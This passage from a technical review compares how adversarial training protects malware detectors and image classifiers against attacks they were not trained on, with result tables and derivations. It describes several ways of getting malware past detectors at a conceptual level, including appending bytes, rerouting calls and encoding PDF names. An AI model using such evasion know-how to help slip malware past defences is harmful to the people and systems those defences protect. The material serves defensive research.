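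The average cosine similarity was 0.89 and 0.92 on the two text datasets analyzed, between 0.88 and 0.97 on botnets, and only 0.39 on malware. The malware attacks also differed in size, with an aggressiveness of about 42 for AIMED and 0.01 to 0.02 for the unrealistic attacks. Training on unrealistic attacks therefore failed where the attacks differed most in both direction and size, as the condition predicts.

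However, AIMED's average of 42 may be misleading. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629 for one of the unrealistic attacks and 0 for AIMED, which look swapped. If so, a few very large changes account for much of the average.

These two measures can't explain why hardening worked completely on botnets but only partly on text. Protection was partial on text even though the two attacks were almost equally aggressive. On Neris and Virut, FENCE was about four times as aggressive as PGD, but PGD training still stopped it every time. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive because the absolute differences are small, but a fourfold difference is still substantial.

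A better explanation is which features the attacks changed. Although PGD altered every feature it could, both botnet attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that stops relying on that number blocks the main way to evade it. Text attacks can evade a model in many more ways. In the language model's internal representation, the TextFooler examples were more spread out than the misspelled ones, so misspellings probably covered only some of the model's weaknesses.

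Another problem with the malware comparison is that the experimenters generated the PGD examples with a separate neural network, because PGD needs gradients and a random forest has none. Examples that fool the network may not exploit the forest's weaknesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and also failed. But it illustrates the complaint by Bostani and colleagues that studies had examined factors such as realism in isolation. The type of classifier, the model under attack and the strength of the attack can all affect the result.

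### Realistic training examples can fail too

A training attack can satisfy every known constraint and still miss some of the features a real attacker changes. When the experimenters enforced the constraints, all of the MoEvA2 examples satisfied them, compared with 2% when they didn't. Training on the examples didn't protect against AIMED in either case. MoEvA2 changed only the features for how often each byte value occurs, apparently because their constraints were easiest to satisfy. AIMED also changed features for the functions a program imports.

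*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) compares training on working files altered at random with training on working files altered to exploit the detector's weaknesses. The researchers hardened the detector, MalConv, against three attacks that preserve a program's function. Displacement moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, instruction replacement substitutes equivalent code, and the third attack appends bytes to the end of the file. All three normally use the detector's gradients to choose the most evasive changes, so the researchers also made versions that choose changes at random.

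| Attack | Success without hardening | After training on random changes | After training on guided changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% |

For instruction replacement, random training had no effect, and the success rate stayed at 26%. Guided training reduced it to 10% on average.

They then tried the reverse, training on broken files that exploited the detector's weaknesses. The method for making these files, called Greedy, replaces the most influential 1% of a file's bytes with the most evasive values, even if the program can no longer run. Training on these files reduced the success of displacement by 26%, instruction replacement by 16% and appended bytes by 36%. They were therefore more useful than working files with random changes, although training on the real attacks was far better.

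Greedy training also reduced detection of unmodified malware the most. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share caught fell from 96% to 86%, while displacement training kept it at about 95%. Raising Greedy's limit to 3% or 5% of the bytes lowered detection much further and made the attacks more successful. A larger set of impossible changes may cover more of what real attackers do, but learning to resist them can reduce the detector's accuracy so much that it becomes easier to evade.

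Protection also varied between realistic attacks. Displacement training cut the average success of instruction replacement to 15%, close to what training on instruction replacement achieved, but appended bytes still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on instruction replacement did little against displacement. Training on all three attacks reduced their success to between 13% and 21% and kept detection of unmodified malware at 91%. File changes not used in training, such as renaming and adding sections, succeeded 51% of the time against this detector, compared with 77% against the original. Some of these changes occasionally broke the files.

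Tong and colleagues found much worse failures when they tested their PDF detectors on other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add to malware, got every file past most of the detectors trained on EvadeML, but none past those trained on feature changes that left the conserved features fixed. Tong and colleagues did not build actual PDFs with the added features, but they argue that adding the corresponding objects would be feasible.

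Another attack disguised the names of important PDF entries by writing their letters as numerical codes. It succeeded 70% of the time against the actual-value version of PDFRate trained on EvadeML, and never against the version trained on feature changes. EvadeML starts from real files and finds particular ways past the detector, and the experimenters used only 40 files in training. The feature-space attack could change almost any feature, so it probably covered more of the ways later attacks might work. McFadden and colleagues similarly credited variety for the better protection Android detectors got from training against their learned attacker.

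Sometimes the detector's features are the problem. The reverse mimicry attack puts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, at paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't read. It got a substantial share of files past detectors that used only conserved features. Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors based on file structure may be inherently hard to protect.

Later work, such as the antivirus experiment by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, has strengthened the case for training on feasible changes, at least when the defender knows the attack. However, this training still requires a lot of computation. In Lucas and colleagues' 2023 experiments, one pass through the data took between one and ten days, even with over 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) then worked on reducing the computation required in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours,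 not Months*.

### Small changes everywhere or larger changes in a few places

In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on the Windows detector that reads files as images. They compared one model without hardening, six trained on PGD and two trained on MalGuise, the attack that reroutes function calls in a working program. They updated each model in five monthly windows and measured attack success at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The table gives averages over all windows and rates. "Large" PGD changes are four times the size of "small" ones.

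| Training | Success of large PGD changes | Success of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% |
| Small PGD changes (three models) | 75.9% to 99.9% | 11.6% to 15.0% |
| Large PGD changes (three models) | 12.1% to 79.5% | 10.2% to 14.8% |
| MalGuise on the current month's malware | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise on older malware as well | 100% | 3.2% |

MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD, and even the small PGD changes succeeded every time. PGD training gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the changes, since PGD can alter every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise alters only a few parts of the image. This fits the condition, because neither kind of training covers the other attack's changes.

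The evidence is stronger on whether MalGuise training stops PGD than on whether PGD training stops MalGuise. The detectors trained on MalGuise failed completely against PGD, but real attackers can't adjust every pixel independently and still have a working program. Whether PGD training stops MalGuise is more relevant to a company that trains on attacks that take little compute. The test could show little benefit from that training, because MalGuise seldom succeeded even against the unhardened detector. The results also varied widely between months, with standard deviations of about 7 to 14 percentage points for the PGD-trained models. In a separate check, MalGuise got over 90% of malware past MalConv, so a similar experiment on that detector would be more informative.

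Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine models had detected before modification. This makes the comparison fair, but it means some averages include very few files, with only 54 in September at the strictest false-positive rate.

Training on realistic attacks could also be about as fast as training on unrealistic ones in this experiment. Training on MalGuise attacks against the current month's malware took 0.76 hours per update, including the time to generate the attacks on 30 parallel workers. Training on small PGD changes took between 0.71 and 1.08 hours. The time for MalGuise rose to 18.4 hours only when training also included attacks on older malware. A company that needs to attack only a few hundred recent files may therefore save little time by using an unrealistic attack.

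The condition is hard to use for choosing a training attack in advance, because comparing directions and features requires examples of the realistic attack, and a defender who has enough of them can train on them directly. For defenders who have only a few, Dyrmishi and colleagues propose learning the constraints from those examples and building them into a fast attack such as PGD, or steering PGD in the same direction as the realistic attack. They have not yet tested either idea.

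They also advise trying unrealistic examples on a small scale first, because generating more of them never helped in their experiments on text and malware. But such a trial can only test attacks that the defender already has, and attackers may gain new tools, as they did in the Android experiments.

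## Image classifiers facing attacks and shifts they were not trained on

Image classifiers allow the most controlled tests of attacks a defender has never seen. An image, unlike a program, can't stop working when it is altered, so researchers can run many attacks on the same models and set the exact size of every change. But the experiments involve no real adversary. They measure whether robustness to one simulated attacker carries over to another, or to photographs that differ from the training images for ordinary reasons such as fog.

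### Why resisting one kind of change may not help with another

Each color image in the test collection CIFAR-10 is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit caps the change to each number, often at 8/255, so an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. Spatial attacks instead rotate the image or shift it by a few pixels.

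Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness under one of these limits can rule out robustness under another. In their artificial dataset, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and many weak features. Each weak feature equals a small number η times y, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but for a positive example their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

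An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can't flip the strong feature, but can move the average sum from 300 to −300. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. So a classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, while one that uses only the sum resists the L1 attacker but not the L∞ attacker.

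Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. After the L∞ attack, a positive example usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. After the L1 attack, a negative example looks the same. A classifier must give both the same label, so its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than giving every example the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

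### Training on several attacks at once

Real images are more complicated than this dataset, so the proof shows only that such a conflict can occur. Tramèr and Boneh tested for it on CIFAR-10 by training networks against one attack or two. To train against two, they ran both attacks on every image and used whichever raised the loss more. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can pick the more damaging of two attacks for each image. The last row is the best result to expect if protecting against one attack did not weaken protection against the other.

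| Training | L∞ or L1 attack | L∞ or spatial attack |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the conflict lowered accuracy by only about 5 points when the defender trained on both attacks. Leaving one attack out usually lowered it far more. How well protection transferred also depended on which attack was used in training. The network trained on L1 attacks still classified 53.4% of images correctly under L∞ attack, compared with 71.0% for the network trained on L∞ attacks, but L∞ training gave little protection against L1 attacks.

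An attacker can also combine attacks, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L∞ change. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on the network trained on both. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes did less damage, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a mixture never does more damage than the stronger of the two attacks alone, because its effect on the score is a weighted average of theirs. Neural networks are often close to linear near an image, which may explain the small drop. Rotations don't combine with other changes in this way, so a network trained on each attack separately can still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

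On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together left accuracy at only about 50%. Most pixels in these images are zero, and the network learned to ignore any value below a threshold that the L∞ attack could not cross. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but gradient attacks don't discover this because small changes to a pixel below the threshold don't affect the loss. The training attacks therefore kept failing, and the network seemed robust until the experimenters tried attacks that don't use gradients. Adding more attacks to training helps only if those attacks keep finding the network's weaknesses.

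### Attacks reserved for testing

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on. One changes pixels within an L1 limit, one warps the image, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. These attacks search for the most damaging version of each effect. For example, the snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow adjusted this way fooled classifiers more often than heavy random snow.

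Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, the benchmark compares each model with specialists:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{the model's accuracy, summed over six attack strengths}}{\text{the best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same strengths}}$$

A score of 50 means the model did half as well as networks trained on the attack itself. The unforeseen score in the table is the average of this score over the six reserved attacks. All the networks use the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained to recognize 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both limits are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

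| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ limit 8 and L2 limit 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

L∞ training with a limit of 4 tripled the unforeseen score and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points, so Kang and colleagues understate their results when they conclude that existing defenses give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Stronger L∞ training is a better example of the problem. Raising the limit from 8 to 32 improved the score on the training attack but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by about 10 points, so a developer who tested only L∞ attacks would have chosen a model that was less robust to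 unforeseen ones.

L2 training carried over best to the reserved attacks, and adding L∞ attacks to it doubled the computation for almost no gain. L1, one of the reserved attacks, is closely related to L2, so the average somewhat favors L2 training. But L2 training also substantially raised the scores for warping, snow and Gabor noise, though not for fog.

More varied training images also helped. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each photograph, raised another ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy, but its score against JPEG changes stayed at 1.8. Some of the transfer credited to adversarial training may therefore come from varied examples rather than from the search for the worst change, though random variety alone achieved less.

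In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the benchmark under the same title. The new version has nineteen attacks, including new ones such as Kaleidoscope, which lays colored polygons over the image. The main score is now a plain average of accuracy against eight of the attacks at medium strength. The table shows results for a few of the models, tested on the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection.

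| Model | Clean accuracy | Average over eight attacks | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no hardening | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no hardening | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no hardening | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

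Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training. For these two ResNet-50 models, L2 training's advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, L∞ training averages 10.4% and L2 training 10.2%. Including a single attack that happens to resemble the training attack can therefore change which method looks more general.

Larger models trained on more data did about as well without hardening. DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, had the highest average, and ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 19.2% even though an L∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The hardened ViT-base did much better than DINOv2 against JPEG changes and much worse against Kaleidoscope. These models differ in size, training data and hardening, so the table can't show how much hardening would add to a model like DINOv2. But comparing hardened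 models with an old, unprotected ResNet-50 makes hardening look more necessary than it may be.

### A limit based on what people notice

Another approach is to train against a much wider set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted the set to include any change that people would not notice, whether it alters colors, shapes or single pixels. Since nobody can ask a person about every training image, they used a neural network to estimate how different two images look:

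$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Here φ(x) lists the network's internal responses to image x, rescaled so that layers of different sizes count about equally. Shifting an image by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but may hardly change these responses, so the distance stays small. In a survey covering seven kinds of change, the distance agreed well with people's judgments of how noticeable each change was.

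Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min-max objective but allows any change for which this distance is at most ε. Searching for the worst allowed change is harder because the limit depends on a neural network. The attack therefore maximizes the classifier's error minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, and adjusts the penalty until the image is within the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their classifier on five attacks left out of its training: L∞, L2, JPEG, spatial warping and recoloring. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under all five. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 32.5% after perceptual training, 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. This strict measure can make a classifier with one serious weakness look nearly useless, but it is appropriate when the attacker can choose among methods.

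The left-out attacks used procedures that were not part of training, but most of their changes fall within the set that perceptual training covers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on a better set of changes, but weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond that set. For example, perceptual training doesn't cover an obvious sticker placed on an object, which may still fool a classifier. Protection within the set was also far from complete, as the strongest perceptual attack reduced the study's most robust classifier to 2.4% accuracy.

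### Fog, noise and other shifts without an attacker

An adversarially trained classifier may also meet images that differ from its training data for reasons unrelated to any attack, such as fog. Its accuracy under shift is the share of these images it classifies correctly, and its robustness under shift is the share it classifies correctly after an attacker has also altered them. Adversarial training can improve robustness under shift while reducing accuracy under shift.

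*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains how adversarial training affects accuracy under shift by splitting images into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Adversarial training tends to improve accuracy on images with noise or blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, and to reduce it on images with fog or reduced contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies.

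Suppose an animal is 40 brightness steps darker than its background and its fur varies by 5 steps from pixel to pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can erase the fur pattern or replace it with another, but can't remove the difference from the background. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely on broad shapes. Noise and blur then do less harm because they damage detail the classifier no longer uses, but fog can hide the shapes it relies on.

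In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, fog was the only reserved attack against which L2 training didn't help much, which fits this account. Their fog was adversarial, though, so this result doesn't directly measure accuracy on ordinary foggy photographs. The account also can't be used to predict the outcome for every model. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its architecture and training data as well as the training method. They also changed these sensitivities directly by adding a penalty during training, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. A developer who expects noisy images may therefore not need a simulated attacker.

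*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models on attacked and shifted versions of ImageNet. For a given architecture, it found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts. Pre-training on more data, or on unlabeled data, significantly improved robustness to natural shifts. It is therefore doubtful that adversarial training helps with shifts in general, although AdvProp, a scheme described in the next section, did improve accuracy on shifted image sets.

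*OODRobustBench* (2024) tested hardened models by attacking them on shifted images and found them considerably less robust than on familiar images. The models that were most robust on familiar images also tended to be most robust on shifted ones, in a roughly linear relationship. A developer can therefore use robustness on familiar images to choose between hardened models, but should expect a lower score in use. The relationship does not show whether a hardened model classifies unattacked foggy photographs better than an ordinary one.

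### Attacks of unknown strength

More recent work seeks one model that can resist attacks of many strengths. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks on L∞ attacks of different sizes and tested each at every size. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18, with their own model, the Threat Conditional Network, in the last row.

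| Training limit | Unattacked | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Threat Conditional Network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

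Robustness learned at one attack size often transferred well to others, although Hou and Liu say it generalizes poorly. Training at 1/255 raised accuracy against attacks four times as large from 0.1% to 51.0% and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by only 2 points. Training at 8/255 kept accuracy within about 7 points of the best specialist against every smaller attack. Its main drawback was an 11-point loss of accuracy on unattacked images. These figures suggest that underestimating the attacker's strength is riskier than overestimating it if attacks are common, but less risky if they are rare.

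The Threat Conditional Network takes the attack size ε as an additional input. A small added network uses ε to rescale and shift the classifier's internal features:

$$\text{adjusted features} = (1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon)$$

F(x) stands for the features of image x, and Γ and B give each channel a multiplier and a shift. Training samples a different ε for each attack, with extra probability on zero. The same network can then rely on fine detail when ε is small and suppress it when ε is large. It has only 4.6% more parameters than the original.

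The last row of the table assumes that the network's input correctly gives the size of each attack, or indicates that there is none. Real attackers don't reveal this. When the experimenters set the input to indicate no attack and then attacked the network at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.7%. Setting the input permanently to 8/255 is more realistic. Accuracy averaged over the five test conditions was then 73.1%, compared with 74.7% when the input was always correct, 71.2% for ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of sizes, and 69.8% for training at 8/255 alone. Ordinary training on a mixture of sizes therefore gives much of the improvement over a single training size without the new design.

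The network also did well at attack sizes left out of training. At 7/255, it classified 51.4% of images correctly, compared with 48.7% for the best ordinary hardened network. But 7/255 lies between two of the training sizes, so this test is easier than one with an attack stronger than any used in training.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the new network did worse than the best specialist in nine of ten comparisons. With the larger of two architectures, its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, while the specialist's was 39.6%. One model therefore can't yet replace a set of specialists on harder data. Most of these results come from a single attack, PGD with 20 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted a stricter test as a standard, a combination of several attacks called AutoAttack, because weak testing often makes defenses look better than they are. Hou and Liu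 report that their network also matched or beat the specialists under AutoAttack, but only on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that arrive one after another

A defender who discovers a new attack can retrain from scratch on all known attacks, but this takes more computation with each attack added. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating the existing model instead. The defender first trains a model to resist the attacks already known, then continues training it briefly whenever a new one appears.

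Simply updating a classifier on a new attack tends to weaken its protection against old ones, since nothing in the new examples preserves it. The proposed remedy is a penalty on how far an attack moves the classifier's output scores for an image. This encourages general stability as well as correct answers on the latest attack. If neither the old nor the new attack can move the scores much, the classifier should perform similarly against both. As with other forms of hardening, the risk is that a classifier whose scores hardly move may miss real differences between images.

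Continual robust training does more to make updates easier than to protect against unseen attacks. Like the monthly updates of Android detectors with new attacks, it requires the defender to notice a new attack and obtain examples of it. The model remains exposed in the meantime.

### Detectors whose attackers know about them

A system can reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify every image correctly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The training attacks are designed to find images that fool both networks. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's chosen class a probability below a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of unattacked images.

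The attackers in the test knew about the verifier and tried to get past it. The table shows how many of the attacks that fooled the classifier also escaped rejection. Training used only PGD, and APGD is a variant of it. The third attack starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them against the verifier. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

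| Test attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L∞ limit | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| Refined AutoAttack, L∞ limit | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, L2 limit | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

More than half of the L∞ attacks got past the verifier, but four simpler detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the attacks aimed at them. Nearly all of the difference comes from training the verifier on attacks. When the experimenters left out the training attacks on CIFAR-10, 99.8% of PGD attacks got past it. They had also guided the training attacks to imitate the classifier's internal responses to real images. This guidance improved accuracy on unattacked images, but it also reduced the number of L∞ attacks the verifier stopped.

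The three L∞ attacks differ only in how they search, so their similar results show that protection transfers to new search methods within the same limit. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, protection almost disappeared under the L2 attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a limit on transfer between types of change, but the L2 attack also allowed larger changes. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a total Euclidean change of at most about 1.7, while the L2 limit was 3.0.

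Image size may also explain the opposite result on STL-10, where the verifier stopped more of the L2 attack. The original STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, nine times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image. If the experimenters kept that size, the L∞ limit allowed a total change of up to 5.2, which made the L2 attack the smaller one. Scaling the L2 limit to the number of pixels would separate the effect of a new type of attack from the effect of a stronger one.

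## When adversarial training raises accuracy on unmodified data

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unmodified data. It lowered the Android detectors' average score in the first month, although it raised the average over three years, and most of the hardened image classifiers lost several points of accuracy on unmodified images. A few Windows malware detectors became slightly more accurate. Clearer gains have appeared in image recognition and language processing, contrary to the widely held view that some loss is unavoidable.

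### A dataset in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for that view in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their artificial dataset is built like Tramèr and Boneh's, with a strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak ones whose average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who changes every feature slightly can again reverse the weak features but not the strong one.

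Consider an unattacked negative example with a misleading strong feature of +1. A positive example with a correct strong feature looks just the same once the attacker has shifted its weak features. A classifier has to give both the same label, so it can only be right about the attacked example by being wrong about the unattacked one. But positive examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as negative ones with a misleading one (95% against 5%). If p is the share of examples with a correct strong feature, this leads to the limit

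$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\times \text{error rate on unattacked data}$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% can get at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the data itself.

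*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a related explanation. High accuracy on familiar data often depends on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold only in the setting the data came from, and methods that discourage shortcuts often lower that accuracy. A hardened classifier could therefore do worse at first and better after conditions change, as some of the Android detectors did.

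In real images, accuracy and robustness may not conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated. They proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image could then be both accurate and robust. They attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which either don't make the output change slowly enough or don't generalize well enough to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalization. Their proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but finding one from a limited number of images is much harder.

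### A loss caused by limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that extra training examples can reduce accuracy even if their labels are correct and a perfect classifier exists. Their simplest example is a linear model with three features, fitted using the smallest weights that match its training data.

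Suppose the correct weights on the first two features are 4 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which contains no information about these weights, so the model sets both to 0. If we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 4, the smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2. The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is further away. If the features are uncorrelated and their average squares are λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error changes from 16λ₁ to 4λ₁ + 4λ₂. It rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For example, if λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, the error rises from 16 to 44.

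The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labeled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, mainly on handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were more. The two results may come from different parts of the same curve relating the drop in accuracy to the amount of data. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the drop first grows as data is added and then shrinks to zero.

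If limited data cause the loss of accuracy, unlabeled data may reduce it. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels many extra images. A new classifier then trains on these and the original images, both with and without attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with an attack limit of 8/255. Both self-trained networks used the same 500,000 extra images.

| Training | Unattacked images | Attacked images |
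|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Hardened with PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Self-training hardened with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, compared in each case with ordinary training on the same data. With weaker attacks, the adversarially trained network that used self-training had higher clean accuracy than a network trained ordinarily on the labeled images alone, at every size of labeled dataset. Some of that advantage may come from the extra images.

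### AdvProp: separate normalization for attacked images

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses attacks to improve recognition of ordinary photographs rather than to protect the network. AdvProp raised clean accuracy on ImageNet without extra images.

They suspected that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy because attacked and ordinary images produce different statistics inside the network. Many image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. If a feature averages 2 on ordinary images and 6 on attacked ones, its average in an evenly mixed batch is 4, and subtracting 4 centers neither group at zero.

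AdvProp therefore gives the network a main and an auxiliary set of normalization layers. For each batch of ordinary images, PGD generates attacked copies while the network uses the auxiliary layers. The network then processes the ordinary images with the main layers and the attacked copies with the auxiliary ones. Training uses the sum of the two losses to update the other weights, which both kinds of image share. After training, the developers discard the auxiliary layers and use the main ones for every image.

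Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of image networks that increase in size from B0 to B7. Accuracy on unmodified images rose by at most 0.4 points on networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points on larger ones. They also trained B7 on the same mixture of ordinary and attacked images with shared normalization, which separates the effect of the attacks from that of AdvProp's extra normalization layers.

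| Test of EfficientNet-B7 | Ordinary training | Attacks, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's local texture but keeps its overall shapes. The gains were much larger on these sets than on ordinary ImageNet.

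On B7, training with shared normalization produced nearly all of AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy but only about half of its improvement on ImageNet-C. Separate normalization made a larger difference to clean accuracy on B0, adding 0.9 points. On four ResNets, an older kind of network, training with shared normalization lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Xie and colleagues think that large EfficientNets can represent clean and adversarial images in a similar way, so they need separate layers less. Large ResNets still lost accuracy with shared normalization, so the architecture must also matter.

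The strength of the attack also mattered. Xie and colleagues limited changes to between 1 and 4 brightness steps out of 255, while earlier studies that had found accuracy losses used 16. With a limit of 4, B0 reached 77.1%, compared with 77.3% after ordinary training and 77.6% with a limit of 1. The headline gains use the best strength for each network, apparently chosen on the same images used to measure accuracy, which slightly favors AdvProp on the small networks. B7 reached at least 85.0% at every strength, so its gain doesn't depend on this choice.

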